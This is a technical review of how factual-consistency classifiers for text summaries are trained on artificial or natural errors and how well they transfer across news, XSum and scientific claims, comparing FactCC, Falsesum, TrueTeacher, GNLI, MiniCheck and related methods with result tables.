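Apart from garbled text, FactCC's edits leave out two types of error that models make, which are facts from outside the article and wrong links between statements. Out-of-article and entity errors were the two most common types in XSum summaries, while entity and coreference errors were the most common in CNN/DailyMail summaries. FactCC's edits nominally cover entity and coreference errors, but swapping pronouns imitates only some coreference errors. For example, a model may keep the right pronoun but drop the sentence that said who "they" were.

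The effect is visible in FactCC's scores. Pagnoni and colleagues found that, after controlling for differences between systems and datasets, the scores had a correlation with human judgments of 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.07 on XSum. They then left out one group of errors at a time to see how much each had contributed. FactCC was the best of the tools they tested at detecting errors within a single statement (predicate, entity and circumstance), but its scores had almost no relation to coreference and discourse-link errors.

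FactCC also did better on summaries from older CNN/DailyMail systems than on those from systems built on pretrained language models. Pagnoni and colleagues infer that the artificial errors resemble the older systems' mistakes more closely. This fits how the errors changed, since the newer systems stopped making many of the mistakes that FactCC had learned to catch. A basic older system made errors in 74% of its summaries, compared with 27% for BART. The pretrained systems improved mainly on errors within a single statement, so coreference and discourse-link errors made up a larger share of those that remained.

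FactCC also misclassifies some correct claims. In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) examined 140 of its mistakes on CNN/DailyMail summaries and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of FactCC's mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| The claim leaves out a detail | 31.4% |
| A name or pronoun refers to someone in another way | 17.0% |
| A changed verb, adjective or ordinary noun | 12.4% |
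| Complex rewording | 11.8% |
| The human label was wrong | 9.8% |
| The evidence lay beyond the part of the article FactCC reads | 3.3% |
| Numerical reasoning | 1.3% |
| Background knowledge | 0.7% |
| Other | 12.4% |

The largest group consists mainly of false alarms. For instance, an article introduces Phil Rudd as the drummer of AC/DC and reports that he pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The summary calls him just "Rudd", and FactCC rejects it. Summaries mostly leave out details, but FactCC's training examples labelled consistent keep nearly everything in the original sentence. Chen, Liu and Qiu also link the mistakes over changed words and rewording to gaps in the training data.

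The mismatch also affects tools that never trained on artificial errors, because testing on such errors can make them look reliable. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) tested FEQA, which turns a summary into questions, answers them from both the summary and the document, and lowers the score when the answers differ. They planted one, two or three entity errors in XSum summaries, and FEQA's average score fell steadily from 27.9 with no planted errors to 15.8 with three. But on 250 model-written XSum summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.04 with the level of error, whereas a useful score would correlate negatively.

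### How firm the counts are

These percentages come from small samples. If BART's 100 XSum summaries contained about 100 errors, the 60% extrinsic share has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. But the difference between XSum and CNN/DailyMail doesn't depend on that sample alone, since Pagnoni and colleagues found a similar difference in a much larger set.

Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 14% of the examples in Kryściński and colleagues' validation set. Most of the gap may arise because Kryściński and colleagues labelled single sentences, while Pagnoni and colleagues counted a whole summary as wrong if any sentence was. If each sentence independently had a 14% chance of being wrong, a three-sentence summary would have a 1 − 0.86³ = 36% chance of containing an error.

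Annotators also disagree, and more about the type of an error than about whether there is one. In the FRANK data, kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 for the type of error in sentences that all three annotators had called wrong. Goyal and Durrett each labelled the same 50 summaries and agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. When they agreed on the words, they chose the same category 84% of the time, so they agreed on both about 62% of the time.

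Annotators still disagree about errors in newer data. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people each marked between 144 and 176 errors in the same sets of summaries. Their markings agreed with an F1 of 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the error type also had to match.

Human annotators miss some errors. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, rechecked DeFacto, an older set of human-labelled news summaries. A language model proposed errors, and the researchers accepted or rejected each one. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that DeFacto had labelled consistent, and the total number of known errors rose by 31%.

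If 26% of a test set's "consistent" labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to raise false alarms on those examples, and its balanced accuracy will be at most (74% + 100%) / 2 = 87%. Wrong labels on this scale would lower a good classifier's score, but they can't explain scores of 51% to 54%.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also point out that marking only names and numbers misses many errors. In their example, an article reports that sales passed 250,000 units, and the summary calls this a record without getting any name or number wrong.

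### Errors by newer generators

BART and earlier systems are long out of date, so AggreFact, a later benchmark, groups summaries by the generation of the system that wrote them. Analyses of newer models suggest that their errors are even less like FactCC's edits than those of older models, though no study has applied a single error typology to old and new models on the same documents.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. They then asked the kind of questions a reporter might. Twelve of the 40 answers contained errors, about three dozen in total. A few were invented quotations, but most involved no made-up names or numbers. The models described a document's purpose or audience without evidence, or stated someone's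 opinion as fact, such as a senator's view that TikTok was dangerous.

Dropped attributions would be especially hard for FactCC to handle. The summary leaves out "the senator said" and may copy everything else, so its wording resembles the harmless omissions that FactCC already flags too often. A classifier therefore can't simply learn to tolerate missing details, because it has to recognise which omissions change the meaning. One person labelled all 40 answers, on a single topic, so the study is better evidence that such errors occur than of how common they are.

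Models also still make older kinds of error. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five models write an abstract of the researchers' own unpublished paper, and found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. GPT-5.4 named Claude as the model closest to human quality when the paper named GPT, the kind of mistake that entity swaps imitate. Claude Opus 4.6 counted eight language measures where there were seven. Other errors were subtler. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a finding about which scores a bias inflated, and Qwen3.5 attached a precise but invented range of figures to one of the paper's methods. Liu and colleagues argue that checkers can now catch swapped names and added negations, but still struggle with shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. Eight errors about one document are too few to estimate how often each kind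 occurs.

In at least one setting, summaries of whole books, most model errors seem to be extrinsic. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), 95% of the errors by six models were extrinsic. Of the few intrinsic errors, 54% were wrong relations and 45% were wrong entities. The 95% may be too high, because a checker that misses the supporting passage in a book could mistake a correct claim for an invented one.

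Books and news articles pose different problems, so the rise from BART's 60% to 95% is not evidence of a trend. Benchmarks also define errors differently. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, found that the error types in recent benchmarks overlap but do not match one to one. For example, FRANK's out-of-article errors correspond roughly to "baseless information" in RAGTruth. TofuEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, has separate types for opinions stated as fact and for small shifts in meaning, while FRANK does not. Some of the apparent change in errors may therefore come from researchers looking for new kinds.

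*HalluPeer* (2026) shows that good results on artificial errors sometimes carry over to natural ones, though Belikova and Rykov warn that they need not. A language model inserted errors of chosen types into peer reviews of scientific papers from one conference, and the researchers trained detectors on these reviews. They then searched 1,161 reviews from a different conference and found 20 genuine errors by reviewers. The best detector caught all 20, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%, for a balanced accuracy of 89%.

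Finding all 20 errors could be partly luck, since a detector that catches 86% of errors would do so about one time in twenty. Errors are also so rare here that, if the 22.1% applies to whole reviews, the detector would flag about 250 sound reviews along with the 20 flawed ones, and only 7% of its flags would be right. Even so, it did far better than FactCC did on XSum. Its training and test texts were both reviews of machine-learning papers, and its artificial errors came from a language model following a list of error types, whereas FactCC's came from a program that swapped words. Either the matching domain or the method of making errors could explain the better result.

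## Experiments that change how the training errors are made

An experiment that separates the effect of how training errors are made from that of the domain has to change the method while keeping the model, the articles and the number of examples the same. The clearest comparison of this kind is in *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023), which trained the same model separately on examples from five methods. Each set had 100,000 examples based on CNN/DailyMail articles, half of them consistent and half inconsistent. *TrueTeacher* then tested the classifiers on human-labelled summaries from CNN/DailyMail and from XSum, whose BBC articles appear in none of the five sets.

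### Five ways to make training data

Four of the methods insert errors into text. FactCC uses fixed rules to edit sentences copied from the article. The other three start from the human-written summary, which they treat as consistent.

DocNLI starts with the whole summary and replaces some of its words and names with ones suggested by a language model. In one example, "Tuesday morning" became "Tuesday night". The new words don't have to appear in the article.

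FactEdit, a 2022 method by Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, blanks out one phrase at a time, such as the subject or the verb. A model trained on sentences from the articles generates phrases to fill the gap. FactEdit picks one of the lower-ranked phrases, on the assumption that it will be wrong.

Falsesum, by Utama and colleagues, also fills gaps. A parser first breaks the article and the summary into events and the people, things and places involved in them. Falsesum then blanks out some of these phrases in the summary and gives a small language model the incomplete summary with a shuffled list of phrases. For intrinsic errors, the list includes the missing phrases during training, so the model learns to put them back. When generating errors, Falsesum removes those phrases from the list, so the model has to use wrong ones from the article. For extrinsic errors, the list leaves out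 the missing phrases during training too, so the model learns to make up plausible ones. In one human-written summary, the Australian state of Victoria was in its sixth lockdown. In the model's intrinsic version, Victoria was receiving its first vaccination, and in its extrinsic version, Victoria was going back to normal.

Gekhman and colleagues' own method, TrueTeacher, uses natural errors from model-written summaries instead of planting errors. The team trained five versions of the language model T5, the largest with 11 billion parameters, to write summaries, and used each one to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary by whether it followed from the article. Many of the errors came from weak summarisers. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest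 model's.

### Results on CNN/DailyMail and XSum

The main classifier was the 11-billion-parameter T5. For comparison, Gekhman and colleagues also trained it on ANLI alone. ANLI is an NLI dataset in which people wrote claims meant to fool a model, mostly about passages from Wikipedia. The table gives ROC-AUC in percent, averaged over three test sets of each kind. The last two columns are for classifiers trained on the listed data plus ANLI.

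| Training data | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | CNN/DailyMail, ANLI added | XSum, ANLI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI alone | 81.1 | 85.0 | | |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 | 87.8 | 75.4 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 | 87.9 | 86.0 |

A developer who tested only on CNN/DailyMail would have picked Falsesum, but on XSum the classifier trained on ANLI alone beats Falsesum by 15 points, FactEdit by 19 and FactCC by 20. The ANLI classifier scores higher on the XSum tests than on CNN/DailyMail, so the XSum tests aren't simply harder. A misplaced threshold can't explain the drop either, because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. On the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, the FactCC, FactEdit and Falsesum classifiers scored between 53% and 55%, so they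 were barely better than chance at ranking a consistent summary above an inconsistent one.

Adding ANLI to the training data recovers much of this loss for FactCC, which gains 16 points on XSum. FactEdit gains 8 points and Falsesum 6. But none of the four mixtures with planted errors reaches the 85.0% that ANLI achieved alone. Those mixtures contain the ANLI data plus 100,000 further examples, so the model learned something from the planted errors that made it worse on XSum.

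Whether adding ANLI helps also depends on the model. With the much smaller T5-base, adding ANLI to FactCC's data lowered the XSum score slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%, although training on ANLI alone reached 78.3%. Adding ANLI to FactEdit's data raised the score from 52.8% to 73.8%.

Among the 11-billion-parameter classifiers, only TrueTeacher's beat the one trained on ANLI alone on XSum. Its 0.7-point lead is too small to mean much, especially as one of the three XSum test sets has only 239 summaries. More importantly, TrueTeacher improved the CNN/DailyMail score by five points without lowering the XSum score. With T5-base, DocNLI mixed with ANLI also scored just above ANLI alone on XSum, at 78.9%, a result that Gekhman and colleagues overlook.

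Two of the differences printed in their results are also wrong. Both are differences in the average score on five summary datasets from TRUE, a collection of human-labelled tests. Training on ANLI alone gives an average of 82.0%. Mixing in TrueTeacher raises it to 86.4%, a gain of 4.4 points, not the printed 6.4. Mixing in FactEdit lowers it to 78.4%, a loss of 3.6 points, not 1.6. The averages match the scores on the separate datasets, so these mistakes don't affect the table above.

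An earlier comparison ranked the training data very differently. In 2022, Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples of various kinds to MNLI and trained the base version of RoBERTa, a far smaller model. Averaged over four benchmarks, mostly of CNN/DailyMail summaries, Falsesum came first with 74.2% and FactCC second with 69.0%. DocNLI scored 55.4% and ANLI 53.2%, barely better than guessing. Thresholds may explain part of ANLI's poor result, but not all of it, because ANLI also did badly on the one benchmark where the model only has to rank summaries. Evidently, the choice of model can determine whether a dataset is among the best or nearly useless.

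### What changes between CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Gekhman and colleagues call the XSum tests out-of-domain because the articles are new. The summaries also reword the articles more heavily and come from generators trained on the BBC's flawed summaries. Any of these differences could have caused the drop.

TrueTeacher had an advantage over the other four methods here. Its summarisers were trained on XSum, so its training claims imitate XSum summaries, probably including their tendency to add facts. Its classifier was therefore tested on new articles with a familiar style of claim (XSum) and on familiar articles with a new style (CNN/DailyMail), but never on new articles with a new style. Gekhman and colleagues describe the result as robustness to domain shift, but training the summarisers on CNN/DailyMail instead would have tested that more fairly.

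Copied wording is a weaker explanation than it first seems. Gekhman and colleagues measured the length of copied passages (density) for each method.

| Training data | Density | ROC-AUC on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| DocNLI | 15.7 | 81.1 |
| FactCC | 8.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 3.0 | 69.7 |
| FactEdit | 2.9 | 66.2 |
| TrueTeacher | 2.4 | 85.7 |

Practice with reworded claims is not enough to make a classifier transfer well. Falsesum and FactEdit provide that practice but do not do nearly as well as TrueTeacher. DocNLI copies the most, yet it transfers far better than the other three methods that plant errors.

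The source of the wrong words may matter more. FactCC takes them from the article, and so does Falsesum when it makes intrinsic errors. DocNLI takes them from a language model, so its training data includes extrinsic errors, the most common kind in XSum summaries.

Falsesum was also meant to give classifiers practice with extrinsic errors, but its model often failed to produce them. When Utama and colleagues read a sample of the claims meant to contain extrinsic errors, only 65% did. Half of the wrong claims were meant to be extrinsic, so only about a third of them contained invented information. In a separate experiment, they found that leaving out the intrinsic errors lowered performance by 5.0 points and leaving out the extrinsic ones lowered it by 2.2. But their benchmarks consisted mostly of CNN/DailyMail summaries, and on XSum the larger drop might well come from leaving out the extrinsic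 errors.

### Edits that leave a claim true

Editing a summary to introduce an error doesn't always make it false. Gekhman and colleagues picked one article at random, about a Los Angeles firetruck that sank into a sinkhole, and read one supposedly false summary from each method. Falsesum had replaced "sinkhole" with "water", but the article calls the sinkhole water-logged, so the summary was still supported. FactEdit's change broke the grammar without making the statement false. Only one of DocNLI's four edits, from morning to night, introduced an error. Gekhman and colleagues counted FactCC's change of "firetruck" to "fire engine" as an error, though most readers would take the two to mean the same thing.

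One article can't show how often this happens, but in a larger check, Utama and colleagues found that 14% to 19% of Falsesum's planted errors were not errors. FLAN-PaLM's labels were somewhat more accurate. Researchers who read 100 TrueTeacher examples agreed with 89 of the labels, including 49 of the 50 "inconsistent" ones but only 40 of the 50 "consistent" ones. FLAN-PaLM therefore tends to miss errors, whereas a corruption program tends to label consistent summaries as inconsistent.

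Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the labels or the summaries mattered more by changing the labels in both datasets. They had FLAN-PaLM relabel Falsesum's summaries, and they flipped some of TrueTeacher's labels at random until these were about as inaccurate as Falsesum's. The table gives ROC-AUC for the 11-billion-parameter T5 on the same five datasets, with ANLI always included in the training data.

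| Summaries | Less accurate labels | FLAN-PaLM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum's edited human summaries | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| TrueTeacher's model-written summaries | 85.5 | 86.4 |

Better labels alone close 4.5 points of the 5.6-point gap between Falsesum and TrueTeacher, and natural errors alone close 4.7. Much of Falsesum's weakness therefore seems to come from wrong labels, not just unrealistic errors.

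The experiment has limitations, though. The averages mix CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so we can't tell from them which change would repair the drop on XSum. The comparison is also uneven, because a model can more easily ignore labels flipped at random than labels whose errors follow a pattern. Gekhman and colleagues estimated Falsesum's accuracy from the claims written to be wrong and didn't check the human summaries that it labels consistent.

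More accurate labels also stop improving the classifier at some point. Gekhman and colleagues removed examples that FLAN-PaLM was unsure about, which they estimated made the labels about five percentage points more accurate, but the classifier's score fell from 86.4% to 86.0%.

### Recognising artificial errors from another method

Developers can also test a classifier on artificial errors that a different method produced. Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2023), in *NonFactS*, tried this with Falsesum and a method of their own. The program for their own method cuts a human-written summary in half and has a language model complete it from the article and a list of words. During training, the list contains some of the right words. When the program generates artificial errors, the list contains only other words from the article, and the program hides every word in the article that occurs in the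 correct summary. In their example, the correct summary describes Shanghai as a unique city in China, and the model's completion describes it as a hub for housing.

A classifier trained on NonFactS data correctly labelled 80.7% of Falsesum's examples, and one trained on Falsesum data correctly labelled 78.4% of the NonFactS examples. In each case the method of making errors was new to the classifier, but the articles came from the same collection. On natural errors, the NonFactS classifier had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% on the CNN/DailyMail examples that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled, but only 53.2% on XSum summaries. The Falsesum classifier scored 87.7% and 51.1% respectively. The scores of about 80% on another method's errors did not predict the low scores on XSum.

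Classifiers may detect some artificial errors without using the article. A RoBERTa model given only the claim labeled 69% of the NonFactS examples correctly. In *Energy-Based Constraint Networks*, Shinde (2026) trained a small network to tell Wikipedia paragraphs from versions with six kinds of edit, including shuffled sentences, swapped names and added negations. The network was right on 93.4% of the pairs with those edits, and on 87.2% of the pairs with nine kinds that were absent from its training. It detected 90% of substituted names and 77% of changed numbers without any source document. It relied only on how well the parts of each paragraph fitted together, so it may miss an invented fact in a fluent summary.

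Soleimani and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar articles explained the XSum result. They made training data from XSum itself, but balanced accuracy on XSum summaries stayed between 50% and 55%. This agrees with Goyal and Durrett's result and has the same weakness, because the training data again include the BBC's summaries as consistent examples. In another version, they replaced the summaries with random article sentences, and most of the scores were again close to chance. But they had first removed each sentence from its article, so the rest of the article may not have supported it. Neither version shows how well a classifier would do if it were trained on XSum articles with reliable labels.

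The NonFactS paper attributes the poor XSum scores to annotators having marked garbled text as inconsistent, such as a summary that gives a man called Barron a wife called Barron. The false summaries NonFactS generates are all grammatical, so its classifier gets no practice with such text. Invented names are another likely cause, because the classifier's training errors used words from the article. A program that only checks whether the names in a summary occur in the article scored 63.3% on the same data, ten points more than the classifier.

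### Writing new claims in many domains

In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used language models to generate the texts, claims and labels instead of editing summaries. One model generated short texts in 38 domains, including legal documents, recipes, phone conversations and research abstracts. A second model, tuned on MNLI, generated a claim and its label for each text. The resulting dataset, GNLI, has about 685,000 examples.

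The quality of the second model mattered. When Hosseini and colleagues tried a version with 3 billion parameters, many of its claims copied part of the text or just added a negation, much like FactCC's, and were of little use for training. The 540-billion-parameter version wrote freer claims, and its labels matched the majority of three annotators on 80% of a sample. That rate is no better than Falsesum's, but NLI has three labels, and confusing "contradicts" with "leaves open" does no harm when both count as inconsistent.

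Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes on GNLI and on three existing NLI datasets and tested them on all 11 datasets in TRUE. Five of these contain summaries, and the other six cover dialogue, fact checking and paraphrases. The table gives the average ROC-AUC.

| Training data | 60 million parameters | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single existing dataset | 65.2 | 81.5 | 83.7 |
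| All three existing datasets | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The test datasets, including their natural errors, were all new to the models, but many of the test documents came from news and Wikipedia, which are among GNLI's 38 domains. GNLI helped small models most. At 11 billion parameters, pooling the existing datasets worked just as well. Training on 392,000 GNLI examples, as many as MNLI has, gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the full set, so size is not the main reason for GNLI's lead. Hosseini and colleagues did not train on a single-domain version of GNLI, so their results don't show how much the variety of domains contributed.

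Hosseini and colleagues did provide a better test of TrueTeacher. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on TrueTeacher's data averaged 88.1% on the same 11 datasets, 2.3 points more than GNLI. They report only that average, but the T5 almost certainly beat GNLI on dialogue, fact checking and paraphrases as well as on summaries, even though neither the CNN/DailyMail articles nor the XSum style would give it an advantage there. GNLI averaged 84.6% on the five summary datasets, so the T5 would have needed 89.7% on those five for summaries alone to explain its lead. The best classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained, on their full data plus ANLI, reached 87.8% on them.

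### Removing support from the document

A claim can also become inconsistent without any change to its wording. Suppose an article states in one sentence that Anna Weber's bakery has 40 employees and in another that Paul Marsh's shop has 15. Together, these sentences support the claim that Weber employs more people than Marsh. Removing either one leaves the claim unsupported.

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced two methods that work this way. The first starts from a human-written claim, which a language model splits into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. GPT-4 then writes one document containing all the sentences, and others that each leave one sentence out. Finally, GPT-4 checks each shortened document, and the method keeps it only if it no longer supports the fact that the missing sentence was written for.

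The second method uses real documents to keep the training text closer to what users supply. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, and a program removes the passage's sentences one at a time. After each removal, GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the passage still supports. GPT-4 also compares each summary with other passages from the same document, which may support part of it in different words.

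Because the same claim appears with both labels, a classifier gains much less from learning which claims read oddly. The missing support also trains it to reject claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts, which FactCC's edits don't do deliberately. The team made only 14,000 examples and, for its best classifier, combined them with 21,000 from ANLI. That classifier, with 770 million parameters, roughly matched GPT-4 on human-labelled test datasets that contained no planted errors and whose documents, generators and errors were new to it. The ANLI examples may explain part of this result.

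Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, found that the claims from MiniCheck's second method were simpler than real ones. They used GPT-4o to count how many connected relations in the document a reader needs to verify each claim. One relation was enough for 71% of these MiniCheck claims, but for only 43% to 51% of the supported claims that language models wrote in RAGTruth.

They therefore built more complicated claims. GPT-4o lists the relations between the people, things and places in a document, and a program selects a chain of three or four. GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain, then rewrites the document without one of the relations. The edit determines the label, as in FactCC, so no model is needed to label the result. If the edit fails to remove the support for the claim, the label will again be wrong. Most of the added training data, 14,646 of 16,714 examples, came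 instead from existing questions that can only be answered by combining several passages. GPT-4o turned these questions into statements.

With these additions, the average on natural errors was one to three points higher than MiniCheck's when Lei and colleagues tuned the threshold for each test dataset. But with a fixed threshold, only one of three base models improved.

Lei and colleagues also tested directly whether the classifiers detect missing support. They took supported claims from Wikipedia that need several sentences of evidence and removed enough sentences that no remaining combination supported the claim. A good classifier should accept the claim with the full document and reject it with the shortened one. The first column of figures below is calculated from two rates that they report.

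| Base model and training data | Supported claims accepted | Share of those rejected after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MiniCheck | 71% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, FactCG | 45% | 54% |
| DeBERTa, MiniCheck | 70% | 38% |
| DeBERTa, FactCG | 76% | 45% |
| Flan-T5, MiniCheck | 78% | 37% |
| Flan-T5, FactCG | 71% | 46% |

FactCG's data improved both figures only for DeBERTa. The RoBERTa classifier rejected more claims after part of the evidence was removed, but it also rejected many more claims that the full document supported. Even the DeBERTa classifier still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted before the removal. Training on documents with missing support has evidently not taught these classifiers to check every part of a claim.

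### Training on errors that nobody planted

By 2026, language models were cheap enough to label natural errors in large numbers, as TrueTeacher had done with summaries. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-4o-mini's solutions to maths problems, had four other models mark the wrong passages, and trained a detector on these marks. The detector checks whether reasoning is correct, whereas a consistency classifier checks whether a document supports a claim. But the experiment varies the generator and the domain separately, which few others do.

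The table gives F1 for finding the wrong words in flawed answers. GPT-5 and another strong model supplied the reference labels. For the last column, Min and colleagues also trained on maths solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash and programming answers by both generators.

| Test | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's maths | With the added data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Maths, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 42.5 |
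| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 49.4 | 73.6 |
| Programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.4 | 68.2 |

Although the training errors were natural, the detector lost 15 points in a new domain, 23 with a new generator and 42 with both. Adding programming examples more than made up for the loss from the change of domain. Adding Gemini's maths solutions hardly improved detection of errors in them, so a lack of examples was not the only problem. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to locate, or the reference labels for them may be less reliable.

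The detector performed much better with two other new generators, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen model, so a good result on one new generator is weak evidence of how well the detector will do on another.

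## Tests on scientific and biomedical text

Most of the tests described so far used news articles. In *FACTKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers built for news summaries on three datasets of medical and scientific claims, without training them on any scientific examples. Two of the classifiers, FactCC and Falsesum, were trained on artificial errors. A third tool, SummaC (Laban and colleagues, 2022), splits the document and the summary into sentences and compares them with an NLI model.

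### Three datasets of scientific claims

In *COVID-Fact*, Saakyan, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2021) built the first dataset, CovidFact, from a Reddit forum whose moderators require every post to link to a scientific or official source. The post titles supplied 1,296 true claims, which a program turned into 2,790 false ones. The program used BERT to find the most important words in a claim and a language model trained on COVID-19 papers to suggest replacements. An NLI model then selected up to three results that contradicted the original claim. For example, the program replaced "prevent" with "facilitate" in a claim that electrostatic spraying will prevent the spread of COVID-19.

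*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, whose 1,409 claims come from sentences in which one biomedical paper cites another. Experts and students rewrote these sentences as short claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract. An expert negated some of the claims to create false ones, avoiding obvious words such as "not". Other annotators then compared each claim with the abstract.

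Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues built HealthVer (*Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, 2021) by entering 80 questions about COVID-19 into Bing and extracting 1,855 claims from the results, mostly from news articles, blogs and social media. They paired these claims with statements from scientific abstracts to make 14,330 pairs. *Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (2024) points out that the false claims in HealthVer are ones people really made, while those in most similar datasets are negated true claims. This makes HealthVer the only one of the three datasets whose false claims were not written for it.

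SciFact and HealthVer, unlike CovidFact, have a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Feng and colleagues removed the examples with this label because their classifiers output only two labels.

| Dataset | Original size | Pairs Feng and colleagues kept | Share supported | Pairs in the test portion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CovidFact | 4,086 claims | 1,257 | 32% | 317 |
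| HealthVer | 14,330 pairs | 4,447 | 62% | 599 |
| SciFact | 1,409 claims | 773 | 66% | 209 |

Removing the third label doesn't explain all of the reduction. Feng and colleagues used reorganised versions of the datasets, and the HealthVer version described on Hugging Face checks claims against whole abstracts instead of single statements, which would merge several pairs about the same claim and abstract into one.

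Removing claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts should also have made the test easier for FactCC. Such claims correspond to extrinsic errors, which FactCC's edits don't produce.

### Scores near chance

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. A plus sign marks a version also trained on human-labelled news summaries. The RoBERTa classifier was trained only on those labelled summaries.

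| Classifier | All news | CNN/DailyMail only | XSum only | CovidFact | HealthVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 76.0 | 69.0 | 55.9 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 42.7 |
| Falsesum | 78.9 | 53.7 | 61.1 | 50.6 | 56.8 | 45.7 |
| SummaC | 86.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 57.6 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| FactCC+ | 83.9 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 51.1 | 49.5 | 48.6 |
| Falsesum+ | 84.2 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 57.3 | 51.9 |
| RoBERTa | 76.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
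| Random guessing | | | | 52.7 | 46.8 | 49.0 |

All of these classifiers did much worse on scientific claims than on the full set of news summaries. FactCC fell from 76.0% to between 42.7% and 52.3%, which is no better than guessing. (Feng and colleagues' own classifier, FactKB, reached 60% to 65% in its best version.)

The scores for random guessing come from an actual run, so they differ from 50% by chance. Because the test sets are small, a classifier that guesses would usually score anywhere within about six points of 50% on CovidFact, four on HealthVer and seven on SciFact. FactCC's 42.7% on SciFact is only just outside that range, so it needs no special explanation. SummaC's scores on CovidFact and SciFact are above the range, as is Falsesum's on HealthVer, so these classifiers learned something useful, though not much.

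The size of the drop is misleading, however. Each classifier scores higher on all the news summaries together than on either the CNN/DailyMail part or the XSum part. This can happen because most CNN/DailyMail summaries are consistent and most XSum summaries are not. Suppose there are 100 of each, and 80 of the CNN/DailyMail summaries are consistent but 20 of the XSum summaries are. A program that accepts every CNN/DailyMail summary and rejects every XSum summary has a balanced accuracy of 80% on the full set, but 50% on each part, because it gives every summary in a part the same label.

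The separate scores are a fairer baseline. FactCC's 55.9% on XSum was already close to chance, so its score fell little from there on scientific text. SummaC's score drops most clearly, from 72–75% on the two kinds of news to 53–60% on scientific claims. But SummaC relies mainly on an NLI model trained on human-written pairs, so artificial errors are unlikely to explain the drop.

Falsesum's news scores may also contain a mistake. Feng and colleagues report an F1 of 78.2 on all the news summaries, but 34.6 and 64.3 on the two parts. The overall F1 should lie between the scores for the parts, because it is calculated from counts of right and wrong answers, which add up across the parts.

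Badly placed thresholds probably explain some of the poor results on scientific claims. FactGraph, another classifier trained on human-labeled news, had a balanced accuracy of 55.1% on HealthVer and an F1 of only 24.3. The scores for random guessing suggest that F1 here measures how well a classifier finds supported claims. If so, FactGraph accepted about 14% of the supported claims and 4% of the unsupported ones. It rejected nearly everything but accepted supported claims at more than three times the rate of unsupported ones, so a lower threshold might have helped. Feng and colleagues don't report ROC-AUC, which would show how much.

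### Causes other than artificial errors

Artificial errors alone do not seem to explain the low scores on scientific claims, because a classifier that also learned from real errors did little better. FactCC+ was also trained on human labels from a collection of 9,567 news summaries, and it scored 8 points higher than FactCC on all the news summaries. On the scientific claims it scored 51.1%, 49.5% and 48.6%, an average less than one point above FactCC's and about the same as guessing. Human labels from another domain were evidently not enough, just as labels from XSum were not enough for CNN/DailyMail in Goyal and Durrett's experiment.

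The RoBERTa classifier, which was not trained on artificial errors, did somewhat better, averaging 57% against FactCC+'s 50%. This may be because FactCC+ kept shortcuts it had learned from artificial errors, or because FactCC was built on BERT, an older and generally weaker model than RoBERTa. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train the same model with and without artificial errors and test both versions on scientific claims.

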